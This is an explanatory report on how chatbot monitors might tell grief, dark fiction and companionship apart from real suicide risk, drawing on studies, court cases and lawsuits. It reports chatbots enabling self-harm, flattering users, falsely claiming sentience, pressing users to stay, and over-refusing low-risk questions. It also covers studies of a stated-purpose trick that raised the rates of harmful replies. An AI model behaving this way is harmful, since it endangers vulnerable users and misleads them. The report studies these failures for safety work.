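A monitor that follows someone for months would face a different problem if it expected steady improvement. *Inevitable Loss and Prolonged Grief in Police Work* reports that long-term studies usually find three patterns. Most people return to their normal functioning fairly soon, others recover over a year or two, and a minority grieve intensely for several years or more. The proportions depend on the type of loss and how grief is measured.

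*Early indicators of problematic grief trajectories following bereavement* followed 166 bereaved people in the Netherlands from about six months after the death to about eighteen:

| Grief symptoms over the year | Share |
|---|---|
| Stayed high | 6% |
| Stayed moderate | 35% |
| Moderate, falling slightly | 33% |
| Stayed low | 26% |

A third of these people belonged to a group that improved, and that group improved only slightly. A monitor that treated a lack of improvement as a warning would have flagged the other two thirds, including the quarter who had few symptoms all along. The study measured grief only twice, so it can't show how grief rose and fell in between.

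Grief can ease more slowly after a violent death. *Different Trajectories of Prolonged Grief in Bereaved Family Members After Terror* (Kristensen, Dyregrov and Gjestad, 2020) studied 129 parents and siblings of people killed in the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya. Between 18 and 40 months after the attack, grief was high but fell slowly in 64% of them, and stayed high in 13%. Severe grief in the second year was usual for these relatives.

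These studies tracked grief, not suicidal intent, so they don't show whether someone whose grief never eases is in danger of suicide, or whether someone whose grief is easing is safe on a given night.

### When grief becomes a disorder

Two diagnostic manuals now recognise prolonged grief disorder: DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of DSM-5, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Their criteria differ:

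| | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 months since the death (6 for children and adolescents) | Grief has lasted an atypically long time, at least 6 months |
| Core symptoms | Intense longing for the person, preoccupation with thoughts or memories of them, or both, nearly every day for the last month | Persistent, pervasive longing or preoccupation |
| Other symptoms | At least three of eight: feeling that part of oneself has died, disbelief, avoiding reminders, intense emotional pain, difficulty returning to life, numbness, feeling that life is meaningless, intense loneliness | Intense emotional pain, such as sadness, guilt, anger, denial, blame or difficulty accepting the death, with no set number of symptoms |
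| Effect on life | Significant distress or impairment | Significant impairment |
| Social norms | Clearly exceeds what the person's culture or religion would expect | The same |

DSM-5-TR also requires that another disorder, such as depression, does not explain the symptoms better. At three months, the widower can't meet either definition, however dark his messages are. Neither definition lists a wish to die as a symptom, so a diagnosis would not show whether someone is suicidal.

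In the German survey, 4.7% of bereaved people probably met the DSM-5-TR criteria and 5.4% the ICD-11 criteria, but only 3.9% met both. In a British sample described in *Symptoms and levels of ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder*, the rate was 2.4% or 7.9%, depending on how strong a symptom had to be to count. The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* gives a range of 4% to 15%.

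The higher estimates may partly reflect who volunteers for research. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, cites a review of 24 studies in which the average rate was 16% in samples of volunteers and other easily reached people and 5% in random samples. People also choose whether to bring their grief to a chatbot, so the disorder could be more common among those who do than among mourners in general.

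Prolonged grief seems to go with a higher risk of suicide. *Does 'Time Heal all Wounds?'* cites a study of 149 people with the condition, of whom two thirds reported suicidal thoughts and 9% had attempted suicide. Psychiatric News' *Prolonged Grief Disorder* describes Casey, a 57-year-old woman whose son had died of an overdose more than four years earlier. She went to work but avoided her friends, and wished that one day she would not wake up. Only her religious beliefs kept her from attempting suicide. If she wrote to a chatbot every week, her messages might not change from one chat to the next, and a monitor that looked only for escalation could miss her.

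Psychiatrists and psychologists still disagree about whether grief should ever be a diagnosis. The article about Casey defends the diagnosis, mainly because it leads people to a treatment that works. In three trials with 641 participants, 71% of those who received therapy designed for prolonged grief were much or very much improved, compared with 44% of those who received treatment for depression. In the largest trial, an antidepressant relieved the grief itself no better than a placebo.

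Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, objects that any cut-off between normal grief and prolonged grief disorder is arbitrary. Researchers have no agreed definition of normal grief, and some statistical studies suggest that the disorder differs from it only in severity. Severe and lasting grief is also very common after some losses. Eisma cites estimates that it affects about half of people bereaved by unnatural deaths and about a third of Swedish parents whose child had died of cancer. A diagnosis would label a frequent response to a terrible event as an illness. But he accepts that, in many countries, people need a diagnosis before an insurer or health service will pay for their care.

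The trials show that some mourners need more than time. They do not refute Eisma's objection, because a treatment can help people at one end of a scale even if the scale has no natural dividing line. Someone like Casey could benefit if an assistant told her that a specific therapy exists and asked about her wish not to wake up. The widower at three months may need only company and some help with the washing machine.

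### The widower's chat, twice

The following invented example shows how small the difference may be between a harmless chat and a dangerous one. It includes only the widower's side.

| Turn | Benign version | Escalating version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether he can pay the funeral bill in instalments | The same |
| 2 | Describes his wife's last night and blames himself for going home to sleep | The same |
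| 3 | Says he still talks to her while he makes the tea | The same |
| 4 | Writes, "I just want to be with her again" | The same |
| 5 | Asks where to hand in her leftover painkillers before his grandchildren visit | Asks whether her leftover painkillers are still good, without saying why |
| 6 | Asks how to use the washing machine, which was always her job | Says he has told his daughter not to bring the grandchildren on Sunday |
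| 7 | Returns to his wife's last night and says there is no point to anything now | Asks for help with a letter telling his children where to find the will and the keys |
| 8 | Says he has been crying for an hour and can't imagine it getting better | Says he feels calmer, and that he will be with her on Sunday |

Both versions include death, guilt, talking to his wife, the wish to be with her and the painkillers. The first four turns are identical, so no monitor could tell the versions apart by then. If an assistant asked him at turn 4 what he meant, it might find out before the painkillers came up.

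The details that differ are more specific:

- **Method.** He mentions the same pills in both, but in the benign version he wants them out of the house. In the other, he wants to know whether they still work.
- **Timing.** Only the escalating version has a date.
- **Preparations.** The letter arranges matters for a time when he will not be there to explain them.
- **Withdrawal.** He cancels a visit that might have protected him. On its own this is weak evidence, since mourners often withdraw.
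- **Intent.** "I want to be with her" has become "I will be with her".

The dual process model helps with interpreting the practical questions. Learning to use the washing machine prepares him for a life without his wife, while telling the children where the keys are may prepare them for a life without him. Both could pass for ordinary household matters, so a monitor that took any practical question as a sign of recovery would miss the difference.

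A monitor that scored emotional tone would probably rate the benign version as the worse of the two, because it ends in tears and hopelessness while the escalating version ends in calm.

Every detail in the escalating version could be innocent. He might have a bad back, be too tired for visitors, want his papers in order and plan to visit the cemetery on Sunday. But all of these explanations would have to be true at once, and asking him would do far less harm than wrongly assuming he is safe. The benign version doesn't prove he is safe either, since he may have left out whatever worries him most.

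### What chatbots suggest to the bereaved

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how language models respond to ordinary grief. The researchers gave 41 models 19 short case descriptions, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. They included one case of uncomplicated bereavement, three weeks after a spouse's death, as a control because the person probably needed no treatment.

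When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named an average of 5.0 interventions for the bereaved person, counting books and helplines as well as treatments. The average was 11.8 across all the cases and 1.6 for everyday stress, the other control case.

Supportive therapy appeared in 54% of responses about the bereavement. When 29 of the models rated the options from −3 to +3, they gave supportive therapy +2.8 and no therapy +1.8, which suggests that both were reasonable but offering therapy was better. The responses were more cautious about therapy for complicated grief, an older name for prolonged grief. Of the 246 that mentioned this therapy, 211 described it as unnecessary for now or necessary only if the grief persisted.

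The meditation app Calm appeared in 84% of responses when the user asked about apps, but in only 1.1% when the question was open-ended. A mourner who asks whether there is anything to take, download or sign up for is therefore likely to get a list, and that list is weak evidence of whether the model detected a problem.

These results are mildly encouraging, but they come from single messages, without a monitor. They do not show how a model would interpret the widower's question about painkillers after an hour of talk about his wife's death. Published tests of monitors also do not report results for mourners separately, so it is unknown how often a real system would mistake oscillation for escalation.

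### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some chatbots imitate a dead person using that person's messages or recordings. Grief treatment offers only indirect evidence about whether talking to one helps. Therapy for prolonged grief includes an imagined conversation with the person who died, and the American Psychiatric Association reports that online programmes in which mourners write virtual notes to the dead can reduce symptoms. Since many bereaved spouses sense or speak to their dead partner, using such a bot is not in itself a sign of illness.

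But a note can't reply, and in therapy the imagined conversation is part of a 16-session course meant to help the mourner accept that the death is final. A bot that answers in a wife's voice at any hour might instead support the widower's disbelief, or leave him less time for the practical side of his life. It might also comfort him on bad evenings and do no harm. The effect probably depends on the person and how he uses the bot.

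The bot's replies pose a more immediate danger. If the widower says he wants to be with his wife, an ordinary assistant can ask what he means, but a bot playing her might stay in character and answer that she is waiting for him. A chatbot playing a fictional character gave Sewell Setzer a reply much like that when he asked about coming home.

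## How can dark fiction be told from real distress?

In the widower's chat, specific details such as a date and a farewell letter were the best signs of danger. But a novelist writing about a widower may need the same details. Her character may cancel his grandchildren's visit, put his papers in order and feel calm, and this may show only that the story is near its end.

A story getting darker is weak evidence about its author's state of mind because it depends so much on the plot. Anyone who writes a tragedy with a chatbot, chapter by chapter, will produce a conversation that gets darker. Authors also draw on painful feelings without being in danger from them. Morrin and colleagues' doubts about inferring a mental state from a transcript apply even more to fiction, since the "I" in the text may be a character.

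An invented example shows how little a dark scene adds. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who write fiction with a chatbot are thinking of suicide. Suppose also that 60% of them write a suicide scene, and that 40% of the other writers do too. Among everyone who writes such a scene, the share thinking of suicide is

(0.60 × 0.01) ÷ (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.99) ≈ 0.015

The scene raises the chance that the writer is suicidal from 1% to 1.5%. A sign that is rare among other writers is much stronger evidence. If 20% of suicidal writers, but only 0.1% of the rest, mention outside the story that they have put aside the same pills as their character, that mention raises the chance from 1% to about 67%.

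Still, some people do put their own distress or intentions into poems and characters. The two students who carried out the 1999 Columbine High School shooting had written extremely violent poems for their English classes, as the California Supreme Court noted in *In re George T* (2004). That is a reason to read such writing with care, but it doesn't show how many students wrote similar poems and hurt nobody.

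### A poem in court

The boy in that case, George, was 15 and had been at his California high school for about two weeks. In March 2001 he gave a classmate, Mary, some poems with a note saying they described him and his feelings. He had labelled one "Dark Poetry". Its speaker envies the happy, clever students around him, calls himself evil, and warns, "I can be the next kid to bring guns to kill students at school." Eleven days before George shared the poems, a student had killed two people at another school in the state.

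Mary left the campus in fear and later emailed her teacher, who contacted the police. Officers found two guns belonging to George's uncle in the house where George was staying. A juvenile court ruled that George had made criminal threats against Mary and another girl, and ordered 100 days in juvenile hall. His school expelled him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teen’s Poem Not a Threat, Justices Rule*. After Columbine, police arrested several American students, including George, over violent stories, poems or art, the newspaper reported in *Boy’s ‘Violent Poem’ Conviction Is Appealed*.

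The California Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2004. Under California law, a criminal threat must be clear, immediate and specific enough to convey a serious purpose and the prospect that the speaker will act at once. The justices looked first at George's words. He had written that he *could* be the next killer, not that he would be, and he had named no victim. Mary misremembered this in her email, writing that he was "going to be the next person" to bring a gun.

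The justices then considered the circumstances, because surrounding facts can show that an ambiguous text is a threat. George had no history of conflict with the girls, made no threatening gestures and did nothing to suggest that an attack was close. He testified that he was having a bad day because he had gone without lunch after forgetting to ask his parents for money, and he couldn't find something in his backpack, so he wrote his thoughts down to get them out. Youth organisations supporting him argued that mental health professionals recommend this kind of writing as a way to express feelings.

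The court also saw no contradiction between a fictional speaker and an author who shares the speaker's feelings. A chatbot monitor that must label each message either "fiction" or "real" has no correct label for a poem that is both.

How well the readers knew George may have affected how they saw him. Mary and the other frightened girl knew him only slightly. A third girl, who had spent hours talking with him after school, testified that he was mild and calm. She had received a different poem, which made her sad, so the comparison is imperfect. But a monitor, like the first two girls, usually has an alarming text and little information about its author.

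Several well-known writers, including J. M. Coetzee, Neil Gaiman and Michael Chabon, supported George's appeal. According to the Student Press Law Center's *Student poet's felony conviction overturned* (2004), their brief described the literary importance of "dark" and "confessional" poetry and placed his poem in that tradition. They asked the court to adopt a very strong presumption that poems are not threats. The court declined because someone could put a plain threat into verse. Its example was a "Roses are red" rhyme that ends with a promise to kill the reader.

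The ruling is a limited guide for a monitor because it was about punishment. The justices said the school was amply justified in acting on Mary's email, and one added that the authorities would have been remiss not to. A text that is much too ambiguous to support a conviction can still be a good reason to ask the writer how they are.

### What school monitoring software flags

Many American schools now use software to look for alarming writing. The largest body of evidence here concerns the company Gaggle. Its software covered about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts when the Seattle Times and the Associated Press published their joint investigation, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). An algorithm scans what students write on school accounts and devices, and sends screenshots of possible problems to Gaggle's staff. The staff alert the school if they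 think a problem may be serious.

Gaggle's results in Lawrence, Kansas, are unusually well documented because the Associated Press obtained the district's records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports more than 1,200 alerts there in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said the software flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health".

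If Gaggle's staff followed their usual procedure, these alerts had already passed human review. That review presumably removed many other mistakes, but a reviewer who sees only a screenshot may not know that the text belongs to an assignment.

The Lawrence count covers alerts of every kind, including nudity and violence, and relies on officials' judgement of what was harmless. It cannot be used to calculate specificity or sensitivity, because nobody checked the documents Gaggle did not flag. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that is right, a school board might reasonably accept many false alarms.

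Fiction also caused trouble in Vancouver, Washington. Bryn, a student at the district's arts school, had to go to the principal's office after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. Files the district accidentally released to reporters included poems and excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots, alongside serious messages about suicide. Over a year, about 10% of the district's students were the subject of an alert, compared with about 25% at the arts school. Bryan and Lurye do not explain the gap. The arts students may write more fiction and poetry, more of them may be in distress, or both.

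Reading can set off these systems too. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, cites public records in which school software flagged visits to websites with the text of *Romeo and Juliet*, which ends with the suicides of its two young lovers.

The harm from a false alarm depended largely on how the school responded. A counsellor in Vancouver welcomed even mistaken alerts as a chance to meet students she didn't know. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged, and she spent a night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment".

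The software may also prevent some deaths, but no independent research shows that it measurably reduces suicide or violence. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the Lawrence school district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, while current and former students sue over the surveillance.

### Adam Raine and the fictional purpose

The school cases mostly show institutions treating harmless writing as dangerous. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death may involve the opposite mistake, in which a fictional purpose hid a real danger.

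Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and that autumn confided in it about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. He later wrote that it was calming to know he could kill himself. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025, and later discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans.

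They also say that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If these figures are right, a trajectory monitor would have had strong evidence even if it had excluded every message about a fictional character.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its November 2025 court filing argues that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had been at risk for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says that Adam tricked ChatGPT by pretending that his request was for a character, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopaedia article on the case.

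Even if a court accepts that account, whether ChatGPT should have believed him is a separate question. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had repeatedly responded to him as someone who needed help. A stated fictional purpose should carry less weight from a user who has already spoken of his own suicidal thoughts than from someone halfway through a manuscript. It would also matter who first suggested fiction. If a chatbot explains that it could answer a question for a story, a user who then mentions a story has given almost no new evidence of why he is asking.

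No court has decided which side is right. The case is now part of a coordinated California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In July 2026 there were about two dozen such suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). At the start of December, families were still in court in San Francisco over whether the company can be held legally responsible.

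One of the newer cases also involves creative work, though not a request for fiction. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, took up painting before he died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes a canvas with swirling colours behind what looks like a black fence, chains across the top and a message about suffering on the back. His father blames ChatGPT for persuading him that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

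A teacher who saw the painting beforehand would have had to tell it apart from many other gloomy paintings by teenagers, most of whom were in no such danger, even though it is easy to see as a warning now. Role-play adds another difficulty because an invented character may be answering a real question, as may have happened when Sewell Setzer asked about coming home.

### "This is for a presentation"

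Stamatis and colleagues tested how chatbots react when a user gives an innocent purpose for a risky question. They took 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with ten each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance use. They sent each prompt to each model 100 times, answered the first reply with "This is for a presentation", and recorded the model's next reply. A language model then judged whether each reply was potentially harmful. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of replies to the original prompt that were judged potentially harmful, and the second is the percentage after the stated purpose.

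| Model | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 / 13 | 18 / 34 | 31 / 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 / 54 | 58 / 83 | 54 / 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 / 23 | 54 / 52 | 45 / 43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 / 29.6 | 35.1 / 80.0 | 4.1 / 43.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 / 10.5 | 40.1 / 54.0 | 19.8 / 35.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7 / 58.1 | 38.1 / 90.7 | 24.5 / 78.3 |
| Ash | 0.4 / 10.0 | 8.4 / 18.0 | 9.9 / 8.8 |

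The rate of harmful replies rose in 17 of the 21 comparisons, sometimes sharply. Kimi K2's rate on self-harm and suicide rose from about one in eight replies to more than half. GPT-5.2 was the only model whose rate fell in all three categories. GPT-5's rate on self-harm and suicide barely changed, but the model offered to continue with a follow-up in 88% of its replies after the stated purpose, compared with 20% before.

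These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures should not be applied to newer ones. Even GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, successive versions from the same company, moved in opposite directions. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, and they tested the models without the safeguards that companies add to their apps.

Some of the rise may also come from asking twice, because the stated purpose always came in a second message and the study had no comparison with a second message that only repeated the request. The stated purpose was a presentation, and a claim to be writing fiction might work better or worse.

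In a separate test, the same models almost always avoided unsafe answers when conversations gradually reframed requests about self-harm or suicide, for example as hypothetical or academic. That test used only one scenario for each topic. Together, the two tests suggest that models can resist a familiar trick and still give too much weight to a casual explanation.

A chatbot that avoids the whole subject would fail the novelist. In another test, Ash directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated least risky, while all three GPT-5 models always answered them. A typical low-risk question was how many Americans die by suicide each year, which a writer might well need to know. But GPT-5.1 also directly answered 79% of the questions in the second-highest risk category. Stamatis and colleagues warn that directness does not by itself measure safety. Ash's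 caution may also make more sense in a mental health app than in a general-purpose chatbot.

### Judging the scene apart from the writer

An assistant can often decide what is safe to write without judging whether the user's stated purpose is true.

A scene can convey despair without giving a reader anything to copy. The novelist's character can count out pills at the kitchen table while the reader learns how quiet the house is, which chair his wife used and what he has told his daughter. The scene doesn't need the name of the drug or the number of pills. If the assistant leaves those details out for everyone, it doesn't have to accuse the novelist of lying, and someone who is lying doesn't learn a method from the scene.

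Accuracy often matters to writers, but few readers could check a dose, and an author can show that a character knows it without printing it. A story loses more without details that make a scene realistic but can't be used as instructions, such as what a paramedic says to the family or how an emergency department looks at four in the morning. A chatbot that also withholds these details is over-refusing.

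OpenAI's written rules have treated suicide in very different ways, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The Raines say that:

- From 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm.
- In May 2024, OpenAI told it to give users "a space" to feel heard, not to change the subject or leave the conversation, and not to encourage or enable self-harm.
- In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations".

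The Raines argue that the 2024 instructions contradicted each other. These were general rules about suicide, but they would have affected the novelist too. An outright refusal might have stopped her chapter at the first mention of a death. An instruction to stay in the conversation would have let her continue, but without an equally firm limit on details of suicide methods, it could also have helped someone who was only pretending to write fiction.

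OpenAI's moderation categories and Anthropic's crisis banner come closer to distinguishing a writer's own distress from a character's, because neither requires reading a dark scene as a statement about the writer.

The writers who supported George were objecting to a criminal conviction, but their argument also applies to a chatbot's rules. A rule that treats dark themes as evidence against the author would most hurt people who write in the tradition of Sylvia Plath. The court's reply applies too, because harmful information, such as a lethal dose, is still harmful when it appears in a poem or story.

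### The novelist's chat

Withholding method detail doesn't help a novelist who is herself in danger, so the assistant still has to watch for signs that she is at risk. In this invented chat, her character is Martin, a tall, seventy-year-old widower. The last two columns show how much the answers to the two questions can differ.

| What she writes | Is the content dangerous? | Is there reason to worry about her? |
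|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with the funeral scene | No | No |
| Ends a chapter with Martin's line, "I just want to be with her again" | No | Very little |
| Wants Martin to count out his wife's leftover pills | Not without the drug and the number | Very little |
| Asks which drug it should be and how many he would need | Yes | A little, though many writers want to be accurate |
| Moves Martin to her own street and gives him a sister with her own sister's name | No | A little |
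| Asks again about the number, but for someone of her own height and weight | Yes | A lot |
| Says Martin will do it tonight, "while my flatmate is away" | No | A lot |
| Stops asking for any prose, and asks only how long it would be before anyone noticed | Possibly | A lot |

Borrowing from life is weak evidence of real distress because novelists do it all the time. Martin can have the writer's street, sister and childhood without her sharing his plan. It is more worrying when he takes on her present circumstances, such as her weight, her flatmate's absence or tonight's date, because an empty flat tonight could also give her an opportunity to act on the plan.

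A monitor could also separate the draft from the messages about it. In the draft of a first-person novel, "I can't go on" is the narrator's line. If the writer uses the same words while explaining why she can't finish a chapter, she may be expressing real distress or ordinary frustration with the chapter, so the assistant would have to ask.

The assistant can also check whether the answer to a question would appear in the story or change what happens in it. How Martin's sister finds out affects the plot, but what a dose would do to someone of the novelist's size doesn't, because Martin is a different size. The novelist's reaction when the assistant leaves out the number is also informative. A writer may be annoyed but can usually go on to the next scene, while someone who needs the number for herself may lose interest in the scene and keep returning to the question.

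None of these signs is conclusive. A careful writer may ask for facts that she never uses, and an author writing about her own illness may blur the line between herself and her character on purpose. Someone in danger may also keep the story consistent, always calling Martin "he" and describing him as seventy and tall, so that the assistant has no slip to notice. The assistant could still keep the dose out of the scene and ask the writer, outside the story, whether any of Martin's thoughts were her own.

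## When does companionship or therapy-like talk become harmful?

When people confide in a chatbot, a monitor has to judge whether the talk is harming them. It seldom has to work out whose feelings are being expressed, because these users usually speak as themselves. Most such talk is ordinary. People complain about their boss, tell a companion bot that they love it, practise a hard conversation with their brother before having it, or come back every night to the same breakup. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health.

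According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment because users feel heard. But heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, especially for people who already have little support.

### Repetition, affection and length

Returning to a chat every night is weak evidence of harm, because people often go over a painful event many times while they recover from it. The habit also may not be especially strong. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming.

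The length of a single conversation can be a misleading sign of harm. A novelist may work on a chapter with a chatbot for six hours without harm. In Moore and colleagues' study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. The harm built up over many conversations, since each user and their chatbots exchanged more than 20,000 messages on average.

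Even very short chats may change where people prefer to seek support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports a study, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. This shift doesn't mean that they lost friends, but a monitor that looked only at long sessions would have missed it.

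Affection alone is also a weak sign of harm. All 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues expressed a bond with their chatbot, but many contented users do too, and the study had no comparison group of such users.

OpenAI defines emotional reliance more narrowly than frequent or affectionate use. It looks for possible signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened attachment. If 2% of users talked to ChatGPT about their feelings every night, and every emotionally reliant user were among them, only 7.5% of those nightly users would be reliant (0.15 ÷ 2).

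The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because most of the harm happens outside the chat. A monitor can detect that a man writes at one in the morning, but not whether he works nights or his friends have stopped calling, unless he mentions it. In OpenAI's own example of a good reply, ChatGPT tries to find out more. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier.

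### What happens over months

The best reason to worry about companionship is that it may harm other relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and spending less time interacting with people partly explained the link.

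This is an association, and 63% of the original group did not complete the second survey. People whose friendships were already failing might both use the app more and feel worse. An earlier OpenAI study linked extended daily use to worse outcomes, and found that people who saw the AI as a friend, or who became attached easily in relationships, were more likely to be affected badly. It also could not show that any of these factors caused the harm.

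*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research on a possible loop in which people turned to an AI companion because they were lonely, and continued use could then deepen their disconnection from others. If so, the number of nights a user spends talking to a companion matters less than whether they are seeing more or fewer people over time.

### Four shapes of escalation

Researchers have studied change within a single conversation in more detail. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns each between nine chatbots and simulated users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, meaning a fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance. Each also had one of six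 aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot. A language model scored every chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The researchers then used a program to group conversations whose scores rose and fell in similar ways. It found four shapes:

- **Low risk.** The scores hardly rose.
- **Gradual escalation.** Concerning behaviour built up from turn to turn.
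- **Early escalation.** It appeared soon after the first turn and stayed.
- **Recovery.** It rose and then declined.

These shapes describe the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's condition, but they depended on who the user was. Scores climbed steeply with users vulnerable to mania or psychosis, and more slowly with depression, OCD or insecure attachment. They also climbed earlier when users sought dependence or wanted the chatbot to glorify their suffering. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received replies that were much less concerning, so asking a chatbot for closeness or reassurance was not enough to produce the worst behaviour.

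The four shapes are useful descriptions, but they are not naturally distinct categories. The groups overlapped considerably, scoring 0.32 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation. The model that scored each turn was given only one message and its reply, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only because of something said earlier. Clinicians' ratings of the same replies also differed a good deal (a correlation of 0.41), although the model's ratings agreed with theirs slightly better than theirs agreed with each other.

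In a further experiment, the researchers took about 500 conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were also less concerning, and the effect lasted for at least five turns. It was small, at about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it came from changing one message. This is some evidence that the chatbot's own words help drive the escalation.

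### The logs of delusional spirals

Simulated users can't show what happens to real people over months. Moore and colleagues came closer by collecting chat logs from 19 participants. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, often encouraged by the chatbot. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others that the chatbot was conscious. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a living version of a character.

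The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to identify them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

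The order of events doesn't establish the cause. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who already want long conversations may be the ones who send them.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, but they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%, and they encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

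Even in these logs, automatic flags were often wrong. Two researchers read every flagged message and confirmed only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts and 69 of 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements, and they warn that the 28 kinds of message on their list also occur in harmless chats. They don't recommend using the list to decide who is delusional.

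*DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent models using transcripts from 18 people who had been through such spirals, and found that the models still showed the typical behaviours.

### Risk factors that arrive together

Akpinar and colleagues tracked eight behaviours in chatbot replies. Appeals to the user to stay or come back for the chatbot's own sake were the most likely to persist into the next reply. When one of the eight behaviours appeared in a reply, others were between 3.6 and 15.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the same reply.

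The detector flagged 14.9% of replies in conversations from people who had experienced delusional spirals, and 1.5% in a random sample of general chatbot conversations. This tenfold gap is encouraging for building a monitor, but the random sample probably contained few companionship chats. A fairer test would compare people harmed by a companion with people who talk to one every night without harm.

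Behaviour can also cluster without escalating. Akpinar and colleagues compared each behaviour with its average rate across all the conversations, so a bot that plays a girlfriend and claims emotions in reply after reply would score as highly persistent even if nothing had changed since the first night. To find escalation, a monitor would have to compare the bot's replies this week with its replies to the same user a month ago.

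### Companion apps in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the companion apps Character.AI and Replika with four general-purpose chatbots in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated users either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. A language model counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including agreeing with hopeless beliefs, taking the place of professional care and drawing the user away from other people. The companion apps averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

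These are the averages for five of the eight set-ups they tested:

| Chatbot | User has suicidal thoughts | User is planning suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 behaved better as the danger became explicit, while the other four behaved worse. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall average, 1.4. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as Replika, so the label "companion" is an imperfect guide to safety.

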